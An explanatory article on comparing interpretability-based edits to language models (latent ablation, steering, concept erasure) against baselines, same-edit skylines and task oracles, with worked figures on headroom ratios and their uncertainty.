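# Oracle Upper Bounds for Judging Interpretability-Based Edits to AI Models

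## What an edit's score is compared with

An interpretability-based edit is a change to an AI model's activations or weights that researchers choose by interpreting the model's internal parts. They look for a part that represents something unwanted, such as a person's gender in a classifier meant to judge occupation. They remove it or turn it down and report how the model scores. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) did this to a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. Its accuracy at telling professors from nurses by their short biographies rose from 61.9% to 88.5%.

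Judging a gain of almost 27 points requires other scores to compare it with. If deleting "he", "she" and similar words from the biographies gets 93%, there was no need to look inside the model. If a classifier trained on the right labels gets only 89%, the edit has already achieved nearly all of the possible improvement.

The Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* (SHIFT is the name of the editing method) reports 93.7% for word deletion and 89% for a classifier trained on unbiased data, though the latter used a different language model. The 93.7% also needs a caveat, because that classifier read from layer 1 of Pythia, while the one used by Marks and colleagues read from layer 4. At layer 4, word deletion scored 86.5%, slightly less than the edit.

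### The terms

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Its weights are the numbers that training has fixed. The professor-or-nurse classifier is a probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's activations.

Single neurons rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers often work with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. This is a network trained without labels to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For an activation vector x,

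x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each v is a direction in the dictionary, each f(x) is how strongly that direction is present (zero for most directions on any one input), b is a constant, and ε(x) is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. People look at the texts on which a latent is active and give it a label, such as "female pronouns". An edit that changes only latents does not change ε(x), however well someone chooses the latents.

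Ablation means setting an internal component to zero, or to its average, to remove its effect. Marks and colleagues examined the 67 latents that mattered most to their classifier, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. Steering adds a vector to an activation x. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) writes the new activation as x + αv, where v is a direction for a topic or behaviour and α is a strength that the researcher has to tune.

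A spurious feature is a property that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Marks and colleagues deliberately created the worst case, in which every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could label every training example correctly from gender alone. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

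Average accuracy over those four groups can be fairly high even when accuracy on one group is very low, so papers in this area also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of class and spurious feature that the classifier handles worst. Before the edit it was 24.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, because gender predicted the wrong class for that group.

### From the unedited model to a perfect score

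A reference is anything that an edit's score is compared with. References differ mostly in the information they can use. Privileged information means labels, data or outcomes that the edit under test may not use, which here is the balanced set, with its male nurses and female professors. A baseline is a simpler method that gets no more information than the edit and that the edit should beat. A same-edit skyline is the same kind of edit with its choices made from privileged information. A task oracle is a model trained for the task with privileged information.

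The table lists the references in their expected order, from lowest to highest. The word-deletion scores come from the Alignment Forum post, and the other measured scores come from Marks and colleagues.

| Reference | Question it answers | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | Where did the model start? | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Random edit of equal size | Would any edit this large have helped? | 61.8% | 24.4% |
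| Baseline (word deletion) | Did anyone need to interpret the model? | 86.5% at layer 4, 93.7% at layer 1 | 89.2% at layer 1 |
| *The edit* | | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Same-edit skyline | What did choosing without the privileged labels cost? | 88.5% | 62.9% |
| Task oracle | How well can a classifier on this model do with the right labels? | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Perfect score | How many answers are still wrong? | 100% | 100% |

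A random edit is easy to run and gives a useful comparison. Marks and colleagues ablated as many randomly picked latents as in their chosen edit, and almost nothing changed. So the chosen edit's gain came from which latents they removed, not from general disruption.

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), who introduced the dataset of biographies in *Bias in Bios*, had already tried deleting each subject's first name along with eleven words such as "she", "himself" and "mrs". It is debatable whether this word-deletion baseline has no more information than the edit, because somebody must already suspect gender to delete gendered words, whereas a person reading through latents might find a correlation that nobody had thought of.

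For the skyline, Marks and colleagues used the balanced labels to pick the 55 latents that contributed most to predicting gender. Average accuracy was 88.5%, the same as when people chose the latents by judgement, so working without the labels did not lower average accuracy. The task oracle was still 4.5 points higher. Better picks by the same rule would not obviously close that gap, but retraining the probe on the same biased data after the edit did, raising accuracy to 93.1%. Without the skyline, a reader could not have told whether the missing points came from bad choices of latents or from something else.

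Headroom is the distance from the unedited model, or from a stated baseline, up to the oracle or skyline. Here it is 31.1 points measured from the unedited model and 6.5 points from word deletion at layer 4. The share of headroom recovered is the edit's gain divided by the headroom, so 0 means no gain and 1 means the edit matches the oracle or skyline.

### Oracles and upper bounds

An "oracle" has privileged information, but its score isn't necessarily a mathematical upper bound, though people often treat it as one. In the table, the skyline got 62.9% on the worst group, while the human-chosen edit got 76.0%. This is probably because the skyline used labels to pick latents by their effect on gender prediction rather than on worst-group accuracy. The retrained edit also beat the task oracle on average accuracy, though by only a tenth of a point.

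The margin is wider for the other language model in the Alignment Forum post. The oracle, trained on unbiased data, scored 89%, while a classifier trained on biased data with the gendered words deleted scored 92.7%. The post reports this result for one random seed, so the ordering may not be stable. Still, it shows that the right labels don't guarantee a high-scoring oracle, because the score also depends on the amount of data and the training recipe.

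*Self-supervised language learning from raw audio* (Dunbar, Hamilakis and Dupoux, 2022) reviews the Zero Resource Speech Challenge, a series of competitions for systems that learn from sound without any text. One task tests whether a system represents two recordings of "fly" as closer to each other than to a recording of "fry". The low reference for this task was a standard description of the sound spectrum. The organisers could have used the correct phoneme labels as the high reference, but those automatically get a perfect score. They instead used an off-the-shelf speech recogniser trained with labels, which they called the "topline".

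By 2019, a system trained without labels had beaten the 2017 topline. In the 2019 challenge, the organisers based the topline on the recogniser's hard decisions instead of its probabilities, and it scored worse than the baseline for one of the two languages. The organisers had to choose between a perfect score, which was a true upper bound but gave very little information, and the recogniser's score, which was more informative but was not an upper bound.

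Statistics has an older use of the word in which the oracle does come with a bound. David Donoho and Iain Johnstone introduced it in 1994, and Cai (1999) restates it in *Adaptive Wavelet Estimation*. Suppose a statistician observes many numbers, each a true value θ plus noise of variance σ², and can either keep each observation or replace it with zero. The expected squared error is σ² if the observation is kept and θ² if it is replaced. The oracle reveals only which values satisfy θ² > σ², not θ itself. Keeping just those observations makes the expected squared error for each value the smaller of θ² and σ². No choice of which observations to keep, if made before seeing the data, can have a lower expected error.

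This keep-or-drop oracle is very close to a same-edit skyline for ablation, which also chooses what to keep or drop. Cai also considers an oracle that may shrink observations by any factor between 0 and 1. When signal and noise are equally strong, the best shrinkage has half the error of the best keep-or-drop rule. The first oracle is therefore a bound only for keep-or-drop rules. Similarly, an edit that scales latents down might beat the best possible ablation.

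Vincent, Gribonval and Plumbley (2007), in *Oracle estimators for the benchmarking of source separation algorithms*, applied this approach to separating the sources in a mixed audio recording. Using the true sources, they computed the best result that each class of algorithms could achieve on a given mixture. This let them compare whole classes before anyone had written a good algorithm in them. They concluded that it was worth developing methods that drop the common assumption that only one source is active at each moment and frequency.

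"Upper bound" is also used more loosely. Bhalla and colleagues describe their tests of interpretability methods as a kind of upper bound because the tests use the easiest settings, with simple topics and open-ended prompts. Here the term refers to the difficulty of the task rather than to a privileged method.

### Noise ceilings

Neuroscientists came to the problem from the side of the data. They score a model by how well its activations predict recordings from a brain, and since recordings are noisy, even a flawless model would fall short of 1. The best attainable score is the noise ceiling. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the standard formula for the average of n repeated recordings, measured as a correlation:

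ceiling = √( s² / (s² + e²/n) )

Here s² is the variance of the repeatable response and e² is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, the maximum correlation is about 0.71 with one recording and about 0.95 with ten. A model that scores 0.70 is therefore close to the maximum with one recording but well below it with ten.

Nobody observes s² directly, so the ceiling is an estimate. Maier and colleagues find that the usual estimators underestimate it in various settings. One, for example, treats real differences between people's responses as noise.

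An older remedy is to give an upper and a lower estimate. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili et al., 2014) compares models with brains by how different the responses to each pair of stimuli are. Its upper estimate is the best fit to all the subjects' data, including the data it is scored on. This is a true upper bound because no other answer could score higher on the same data, as *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2023) points out. The lower estimate predicts each subject's data from the other subjects' data, and a good model can exceed it.

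*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) applies the idea to probes. Its ceiling is the best possible prediction from the model's full input. This is an upper bound because activations computed from an input cannot contain more information about the target than the input does. On real data the ceiling again has to be estimated, and an estimate that is too low makes the probe look better than it is. Garg also sets a floor, which is how well simple properties of the input predict the target. In one well-known experiment, a linear probe predicted the state of an Othello board from a model's activations with 74% accuracy, which is below the 80% achieved by using only which player placed each disc and ignoring flips.

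Most references for edits are more like the speech recogniser than the noise ceiling. They are trained or tuned models with better information, and no theorem guarantees that an edit's score will stay below theirs.

These comparisons are still worth making. Baselines show whether an edit was needed. When Bhalla and colleagues compared edits based on SAEs, probes and related tools with plain prompting, the edits did change what the models wrote, but they often made the text less coherent, and prompting did better overall. Without the prompting baseline, the same edits could have looked like a success. Oracles and skylines show how much remains to be done, and where. Nili and colleagues advise researchers to look for a better model if the best one falls short of the ceiling, and to improve the experiment if the best model reaches a ceiling far below 1. Similar reasoning works well for edits.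 If an edit trails its skyline, researchers need to improve how they choose what to change. If it matches a skyline far below the task oracle, better choices of the same sort will probably not help much, and researchers need another kind of edit.

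## Choosing what the reference is allowed to know and do

Before building an oracle or a skyline, researchers should write down what information they used to choose the edit under test and which parts of the model they let themselves change. They need both to say what advantage the reference has.

For the professor-or-nurse classifier, Marks and colleagues used the biased training labels, a large collection of general text, and their own judgement of each latent. They used no biographies beyond the training set. They only ablated latents and did not change the probe's weights.

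Knowledge of the spurious feature is easy to leave off such a list. Although Marks and colleagues present their method as one that works without that knowledge, they built the training set around gender, so whoever judged the latents presumably knew what to look for. This weakens the objection that word deletion starts with more information than the edit.

Adding a step to the edit also changes the list. Retraining the probe on the biased data after the ablation needs no new labels, but it changes weights that the ablation leaves fixed. A fair skyline for the edit with retraining would also include retraining, and Marks and colleagues do not report one.

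### When information is privileged

Whether information is privileged depends on the claim the researchers want to make. Mohammadi and Rowlands (2026), in *Are We Measuring Anticipation?*, give three conditions: the system does not get the information from its ordinary inputs, the evaluation takes it from annotators or another source the system would not have under the claim, and a real system would have to estimate it. Balanced labels meet all three conditions if the claim is that an edit works where nobody has such labels. For a company that already has balanced labels, they are an ordinary input, and the "oracle" is a method it could use.

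The effect of better information also depends on whether a model gets it during training or only at test time. Mohammadi and Rowlands trained models to watch a video of someone making breakfast and predict the next action, given a list of the actions so far. A model trained and tested with lists from an automatic recogniser was 30.3% accurate. A separate model trained and tested with lists from human annotators reached 62.3%, which is 32.0 points higher. Giving the first model the annotators' lists at test time, without changing its weights, raised its accuracy by only 14.6 points, to 44.9%. The model trained on the annotators' lists scored just 23.8% when given the recogniser's lists, which is worse than the first model scored with them.

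Researchers should record whether a reference gets privileged information only while they are choosing the edit, or also with every test input. In a same-edit skyline, they normally use balanced labels only to pick the latents, and the edited classifier then classifies each new biography without a label. A reference that receives the label of every test input has a much larger advantage, and perhaps no edit usable in practice could match it.

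### The best attainable score

Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, has a compact notation for all this. Let J be the score, I the information that a method may use, and A the actions that it may take. The best attainable score is

J*(I, A) = sup { J(m) : method m uses only information in I and actions in A }

The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that no method's score exceeds. If some method attains it, it is simply the highest score.

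J* cannot fall when I or A grows:

1. A method may ignore extra information and leave extra actions unused, so every method that qualified before still qualifies.
2. The supremum over a larger collection of methods is at least as high.

Concept erasure provides an exact example. EleutherAI, a research group, describes edits that change activations as little as possible on average while ensuring that no linear classifier can predict a given concept from them better than chance. The basic method, LEACE, applies one fixed linear formula to every activation. EleutherAI also derives a free-form version that may use any function of the activation, which widens A, so the necessary change can only shrink or stay the same. An oracle version also uses the true label of each input, which widens I, and the necessary change can shrink again. If two equally common classes have average activations that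 differ by a vector δ, the oracle version moves every activation by δ/2 towards the other class, making the two averages equal.

These edits are optimal only for the score that defines them. EleutherAI warns that the oracle version can make the concept easier for a non-linear model to extract, because the edit depends on the label and leaves traces of it. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often recovered the concept better than networks trained on the original data. The list therefore needs to include the score, J, as well as I and A.

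### Why low headroom can mislead

Alzahrani uses J* to explain how a test can make valuable information look worthless. The program being tested divides money among ten assets in a simulated market. The market switches between growth, stagnation and crisis, and the program has to infer which state the market is in. The score is the Sharpe ratio, which is average return divided by volatility.

Alzahrani used the best fixed mix of two standard portfolios as a baseline. An oracle that always had the true market condition but could only switch between those two portfolios gained 0.07 ± 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A second oracle had the same information but could use different asset weights for each condition, and it gained 0.28 ± 0.08. The first oracle's gain was low because its choice of actions was narrow, but someone who had run only that oracle might have concluded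 that detecting crises was pointless.

The size of this effect is specific to one simulated market, but the reasoning applies elsewhere. Low headroom under one action set shows only that the information adds little to the chosen score when used with those actions. The information may still be useful with other actions or for another score.

Marks and colleagues report a similar comparison. They used the balanced labels to pick 55 latents to ablate and, separately, 55 neurons. Average accuracy rose by 26.6 points with the latents and 13.6 with the neurons, so testing only neurons would have made the labels seem about half as useful.

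Information and actions are sometimes hard to separate. Alzahrani's highest-scoring oracle follows the best sequence of portfolios in hindsight. Alzahrani counts this as a wider action set, but hindsight looks more like extra information.

Headroom does not always grow with A, even though J* never falls, because a new action can help a method without privileged information more than it helps the oracle. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022), a paper on decision theory, proves that adding a single action makes information more valuable exactly when it makes the decision-maker more sensitive to information. Suppose researchers who have been ablating latents also allow the deletion of gendered words. If word deletion works nearly as well without balanced labels as with them, the labels become less valuable.

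### Splitting the remaining gap

Call the edit's score M, the same-edit skyline's score K and the task oracle's score O. Then

O − M = (O − K) + (K − M)

The gap O − M is the sum of O − K and K − M, and these two terms call for different work. O − K is the part this kind of edit cannot close even with privileged information. K − M is the part that better choices within the same kind of edit would close.

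In the ideal case both terms are at least zero. Let I⁺ be the edit's information plus the privileged information, and let A⁺ be a wider set of actions that contains A. If K = J*(I⁺, A) and O = J*(I⁺, A⁺), then

M ≤ J*(I, A) ≤ K ≤ O

This chain also shows that K − M has two parts. Researchers could gain J*(I, A) − M by making better use of what they already have, but they would need the privileged information to gain the rest. Since J*(I, A) is almost never known, K − M is best read as an upper bound on what better choices could gain.

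Here is an example with invented numbers. A classifier for abusive comments has learned to treat any mention of a religion as a sign of abuse, and it gets 70% on a balanced test set. Researchers find latents that represent religion, set ten of them to zero and reach M = 80%. Picking ten latents with the help of balanced labels gives K = 84%. Training a classifier on balanced labels gives O = 94%. The remaining gap is

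94 − 80 = (94 − 84) + (84 − 80) = 10 + 4

Choosing better latents would gain about four points, so the researchers should probably stop studying individual latents and try another kind of edit. Suppose they then build a second skyline that may scale each latent by any factor, and it scores 91% (also invented). The gap is still 14 points, but it now splits into 3 + 11. The edit and its score haven't changed; seven points have moved from the first term to the second because the researchers widened their definition of "this kind of edit". Anyone who reports such a split therefore needs to state A with it.

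With real references, either term can be negative, because K and O are the scores of particular methods rather than suprema. K − M can be negative if the skyline picks latents by a criterion other than the reported score, as happened with worst-group accuracy on the biographies, or if it overfits a small labelled set. O − K can be negative if the oracle is weak.

O − K can also be negative because the oracle's actions may not include the edit's. The task oracle for the biographies is a new probe on the unedited model. It cannot set latents to zero inside the model, so A⁺ does not contain A, and O may be less than K.

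Alzahrani ran into a similar problem. The portfolio program scored 1.14 when it received clean market data in place of its own simulated scenarios, while the oracle with separate weights for each market condition scored 1.02. The program had recovered 121% of the supposed gap. The oracle had optimised a different measure of risk, so Alzahrani calls it a reference policy and not an upper bound. Researchers should report results like this without trimming them to 100% or zero, because they show that a reference is not the best of its kind.

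### Replacing one decision at a time

Most edits involve several decisions, such as which layer to edit, which latents to change and by how much. Researchers can find out which decision lowers the score most by replacing each in turn with the right answer and seeing how the score changes.

*When and How Much to Imagine* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for a system that answers questions about the layout of a scene in a picture. The system can use a second model to generate views of the scene from other positions. It decides whether new views would help, proposes several short camera movements, and picks the most useful result. The researchers replaced the first decision with one based on ground truth, then did the same for the choice among the movements.

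| Decisions replaced by ground truth | Accuracy | Added gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | |
| Whether to generate new views | 88.0% | 10.7 points |
| Whether to generate them, and which movement to use | 95.3% | 7.3 points |

The gains of 10.7 points from correcting the first decision and 7.3 from correcting the second are conditional, so, as Yu and colleagues warn, they are not a unique division of the error into causes. The 7.3 points are what a better choice of movement adds once the first decision is already right, and correcting them in the opposite order could change both figures. Both figures also depend on the movements that the system happened to propose. The test had only 150 questions, and the researchers give no confidence intervals for these figures. At 77.3% accuracy, one standard error with 150 questions is about 3.4 points.

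Alzahrani's results show how much the order of replacement could matter. The portfolio program takes average returns and a set of possible outcomes from its scenario generator. Replacing only the average returns with clean data raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.020, replacing only the outcomes raised it by 0.079, and replacing both raised it by 0.221. Cleaning the average returns therefore adds 0.020 if done first and 0.142 if done after cleaning the outcomes. Alzahrani acknowledges that this difference may be noise, since there were only six simulated runs.

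When there are only a few decisions, researchers can test every combination. Alzahrani did this for three inputs to the program, which takes eight runs, and averaged each input's contribution over all possible orders of adding the inputs. This average, called a Shapley value, was 0.080 for average returns and 0.139 for outcomes. Averaging removes the dependence on order, but a single number for each input doesn't show any interaction between them.

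A replacement that doesn't improve the score is harder to interpret than one that improves it a lot. Giving the scenario generator the true market condition, instead of an estimate, changed the score by 0.041 ± 0.153. But the generator reproduced only 29% of the true difference in average returns between growth and crisis, so a benefit from better estimates may not have shown up in the score. Alzahrani describes the value of better estimates as unresolved. Similarly, even the ideal latent may do nothing useful in a steering edit if the strength is wrong.

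### References for four kinds of edit

The references from the biographies can be used unchanged for debiasing a classifier. Steering is less straightforward, because the method with the least information may score highest. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. A prompt needs only a description of the concept, while fine-tuning and several steering methods learn from up to 144 labelled examples per concept, which together cost less than one cent to generate. Prompting still scored highest, so a fine-tuned model is not an upper bound here, even though it has privileged information.

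Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) built something close to a same-edit skyline for this benchmark in *Steering LLMs?*. Their edit holds a single SAE latent at a fixed value. They chose latents whose activity best matched the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. With these latents, steering came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters, but scored lower than prompting.

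The comparison with the benchmark's original SAE scores is not quite fair, though. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, which favours concepts that the SAE represents well. Prompting also did better on these concepts than on the benchmark's own, which suggests that they were easier. For a fair comparison, the skyline and the edit should be tested on the same concepts.

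For erasing or changing a concept, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) suggests comparing the edited activations with the model's own activations on a counterfactual prompt, which differs from the original only in the attribute the edit is meant to change. Such pairs are easy to write from templates but much harder to write for ordinary prose. For removing knowledge, the natural oracle is a model trained without the material, which usually takes more compute to produce than any other reference.

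| Edit | Fair baseline | Same-edit skyline | Task oracle | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiasing a classifier | Delete words that reveal the spurious feature, then train on the same biased data | Ablate equally many latents, picked with balanced labels | Classifier trained on balanced labels | Labels for every combination of class and spurious feature; little computing if the classifier is a probe |
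| Steering text | A prompt that describes the concept | Same steering method, with latent and strength picked from labelled examples | Model fine-tuned on labelled examples, though prompting may beat it | Under one cent per concept for synthetic examples; up to a day on one GPU server to match latents with most forums' tags |
| Erasing a concept | Delete words tied to the concept from the input | Same edit, fitted with concept labels; for linear erasure, LEACE with each input's true label | Activations on counterfactual text without the concept | Concept labels, for every input in the case of oracle LEACE; careful writing of counterfactual text |
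| Removing knowledge | A prompt that tells the model not to use the knowledge | Same edit, with its targets picked by their effect on separate questions about the knowledge | Model trained from the start without the material | A second set of questions with answers; a complete training run |

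## Scoring an edit as a share of the headroom

Let B be the unedited model's score, with M and O again the scores of the edit and the task oracle. The share of headroom recovered is

S = (M − B) / (O − B)

If an edit raises accuracy from 60% to 75% and the oracle reaches 90%, then S = 15/30 = 0.5. If the oracle reaches only 76%, the same edit has S = 15/16, or 0.94. Dividing by the headroom lets researchers compare edits on tasks with different amounts of room for improvement, but any error in B or O causes an error in S.

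### The spurious correlation removal score

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned this ratio into an automatic test of SAEs, which they call spurious correlation removal. They started from the professor-or-nurse classifier and replaced the person who judges the latents with a program:

1. Train a probe on male professors and female nurses only. Its accuracy at predicting profession on a balanced set is B.
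2. Train another probe directly on profession. Its accuracy is O.
3. Rank the SAE's latents by how much each one moves a probe.
4. Set the top N to zero and test the biased probe again. Its new accuracy is M.

The ranking uses an attribution score. For a latent with direction v and a probe with weights p, the score is

(v · p)(f₊ − f₋)

where f₊ and f₋ are the latent's average strength on texts with and without the concept. The first factor is how hard the latent pushes the probe. The second is close to zero for latents that are equally active on both kinds of text.

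A latent that moves the biased probe might represent profession, which the edit should leave alone. In one version of the test, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads five texts on which the latent is active and the words the latent makes more likely, then rates how related the latent is to each concept from 0 to 4. The program ablates only latents rated as unrelated to profession. After Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the instructions using 60 hand-labelled examples, the model's ratings agreed moderately with human ratings, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

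The other version uses no judge and ranks latents by their effect on a second probe trained to predict gender. This is much faster, and scores with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81. But gender labels are privileged information, so this version scores a same-edit skyline. A high score shows that the SAE has latents whose removal helps, but not that anyone could find them without the labels.

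B depends on how researchers train the biased probe. In a balanced set, gender and profession point to the same answer for half the texts and to opposite answers for the other half. On the second half, every answer is right about one label and wrong about the other, so the probe's accuracies for gender and profession can average at most 75%. Training settings affect how accuracy is split between the two labels. Karvonen and colleagues found that a probe on the model Gemma-2-2B, when trained with a large batch size, got less than 55% on gender, which left almost no gender bias to remove. A smaller batch size gave a more even split.

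Even then, the Gemma probe relied mainly on profession, predicting it with 86% accuracy, compared with 64% for gender. The researchers therefore reversed the task and ablated profession latents to improve gender prediction, which raised its accuracy to 83%. This is a reasonable test of whether an SAE separates two concepts, but it is quite different from debiasing a classifier.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made the score one of eight measures in a standard test suite and applied it to more than 200 SAEs. They ablated between 5 and 500 latents and focused on the results for 20. Researchers have since used the score to argue for new kinds of SAE. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, cite marked improvements in the score for an SAE whose latents can be negative. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) uses it as one of five measures. Brzozowski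 and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, report that their training method consistently raised the score on Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, their method did slightly worse than standard training for the SAEs with the fewest active latents and better for the rest.

These comparisons may not mean much. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested the score on artificial activations built from known features, so that a perfect dictionary could be constructed. With 10 latents ablated, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 50 or more, better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin advises researchers to stop using the score to evaluate SAEs.

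Accuracy after ablating a fixed number of latents is probably a poor measure of a dictionary, and this is a more likely cause of the problem than the division. If every SAE is scored against the same two probes, B and O are the same for all of them, so S ranks the SAEs in the same order as M on any one task. S can still be a fair summary of how well one edit worked.

### Other ratios of the same form

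Researchers have used the same formula with other reference points. In 2023, a team at OpenAI studied whether a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one, and called its version of the ratio "performance gap recovered". Marks and colleagues use a similar ratio, faithfulness, for circuits, which are small sets of components meant to account for a model's behaviour. SAEBench's "loss recovered" score measures how well an SAE's output can replace the original activations.

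| Ratio | What it scores | Low reference | High reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation removal | Biased probe after ablation | Same probe before ablation | Probe trained on the intended concept |
| Performance gap recovered | Strong model trained on a weak model's labels | The weak model | Strong model trained on correct labels |
| Faithfulness | Model with everything outside the circuit ablated | Model with the circuit ablated too | Full model |
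| Loss recovered | Model running on the SAE's output | Model with those activations set to zero | Unmodified model |

Only the first two use a high reference that has privileged information. Circuits and SAE reconstructions are meant to match the original model, so the original model is the natural top of the scale.

A very poor low reference inflates the score. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model's prediction loss is 3.0 normally, 12.0 with a layer's activations set to zero, and 3.45 with the SAE's output in their place. The loss recovered is (3.45 − 12)/(3 − 12) = 0.95, even though the SAE has increased the loss by 15%. An edit's score is inflated in the same way if researchers start from a model they have made unusually bad.

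### How uncertain the share is

Small errors dM, dO and dB in the three scores change S by approximately

dS ≈ [dM − S·dO − (1 − S)·dB] / (O − B)

This comes from differentiating S with respect to each score. If the three estimates are independent, their variances add after squaring the weights:

var(S) ≈ [var(M) + S²·var(O) + (1 − S)²·var(B)] / (O − B)²

When S is near 1, an error in the oracle's score changes S about as much as an equal error in the edit's score. When S is near 0, an error in the unedited model's score has that effect instead.

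Suppose S = 0.5 and each score has a standard error of one percentage point. The numerator is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, and its square root is 1.22 points. With 31 points of headroom, the standard error of S is 1.22/31, or about 0.04. With 4 points, it is about 0.31, and a 95% interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 1.1, so the edit might have done slight harm or beaten the oracle. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 with 4 points of headroom would take about 37 times as many test examples.

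Garg's results for probes show the same pattern. In an experiment on predicting the force on an animal's hand from brain recordings, the headroom was 0.88. Across five random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.014 for the probe's score and 0.018 for the share of the headroom recovered. In an experiment on predicting a property of molecules, the headroom was only 0.19. The standard deviation of the probe's score was slightly lower, at 0.012, but that of the share was 0.089.

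The formula for independent estimates is usually wrong when researchers test all three models on the same examples, because a test set that happens to contain many easy biographies will raise all three scores. The weights 1, −S and −(1 − S) sum to zero, so an error that shifts M, O and B equally has no effect on S. If the three scores have equal variances and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in the last example falls from 0.31 to 0.22. If the models tend to fail on different examples, the correlations can be negative and the formula will understate the error.

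A paired bootstrap takes care of this without any assumption about the correlations:

1. Draw as many examples as the test set contains, with replacement.
2. Compute M, O and B on that same draw, and then S.
3. Repeat a few thousand times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the values of S.

The draws should keep related examples together. Garg resampled whole building complexes when estimating how well the names of New York City places predict their locations, because places in the same complex have similar names and almost the same coordinates. If O − B is near or below zero in more than a few draws, the interval for S is uninformative, and researchers should report the three scores instead.

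The bootstrap accounts only for the choice of test examples, but S also changes when the probes are retrained with another random seed. Chanin ran the spurious correlation removal test five times on one SAE, changing only the seed, and used the spread to calculate how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be reliable. The threshold was 0.031 with 10 latents ablated, where the average score was 0.174, and 0.086 with 500 ablated, where the average was 0.351. A gain of a few hundredths in one run is therefore weak evidence that a new SAE is better.

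### Choices that change the number

S can differ a lot between average and worst-group accuracy. For the biographies, it is 0.86 with average accuracy and 0.76 with worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is the better choice if the edit is meant to protect the people the biased model treats worst, but it is noisier. With four equal groups, each group has a quarter of the examples, so its accuracy has about twice the standard error. The lowest of four noisy scores also tends to be lower than the true minimum, especially when the groups are close together, as they often are for a good oracle.

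Researchers who test an edit on several tasks can average the values of S or divide the total gain by the total headroom. Suppose one task has 30 points of headroom and the edit gains 15, while another has 2 points and the edit loses 2. The shares are 0.5 and −1, so their average is −0.25, while dividing the totals gives 13/32, or 0.41. Dividing the totals weights each task by its headroom, so a task with almost none cannot dominate the result. Averaging is suitable when every task matters equally and all have plenty of headroom.

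Karvonen and colleagues average the shares, but they choose pairs of classes for which the biased probe gets at least 60% accuracy on both concepts. The two accuracies can add up to at most 150%, so neither can exceed 90%, which usually leaves some headroom.

Values above 1 or below 0 should stay in the average. If an edit is truly as good as the oracle, noise will put about half its results above 1, and trimming those to 1 would pull the average down.

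A share between 0 and 1 can also be wrong, because a negative gain divided by negative headroom is positive. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains the spurious correlation removal score with an invented example in which the biased classifier gets 95% on biased data and the best classifier gets 75% on unbiased data, so the headroom is −20 points. An edit that scores 80% would have S = 0.75, and a worse one that scores 70% would have S = 1.25. The solution is to measure B, M and O on the same balanced test set and publish all three alongside S.

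With only a few points of headroom, it is better to report the raw scores and leave S out.

### An undertrained oracle

A weak oracle makes an edit look better. Suppose B = 60%, M = 75% and a well-trained oracle would score 90%, so S = 0.5. If the researchers stop training the oracle too early and it gets 84%, S becomes 15/24, or 0.63. At 78% it would be 0.83. The edit is the same in all three cases. In general, an oracle that falls d points short multiplies a positive S by

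(O − B) / (O − B − d)

so the less headroom there is, the more harm a given shortfall does. A high S therefore needs evidence that the oracle is strong, such as a check that more data or longer training no longer improves it.

### Floors and ceilings for probes

Garg has studied this kind of ratio most thoroughly, but for probes rather than edits. Garg's low reference, the floor, uses only simple properties of the input, and the high reference, the ceiling, uses the full input. Scores are usually R², the fraction of the target's variance that a prediction explains.

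Garg trained small language-model-style networks to do meta-analysis, combining the results of many studies of the same effect. Each study reports an estimate and its sampling variance σ². The true effect also varies between studies, with a variance τ² that the network is not given. The right weight for a study is 1/(σ² + τ²), so the network must infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter. The probe predicts the logarithm of the total weight from the network's activations. The floor uses only the sampling variances, and the ceiling also uses the reported estimates. Garg generated the data and could therefore calculate both exactly.

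Garg then tested the largest network on data with much more sampling noise:

| | Original data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe still recovered about four fifths of the headroom, because the best possible score fell by slightly more in proportion than the raw score did. The small rise in the recovered share, from 0.78 to 0.82, is well within the variation between seeds. A reader who saw only the raw score might conclude that the network's internal representation got much worse.

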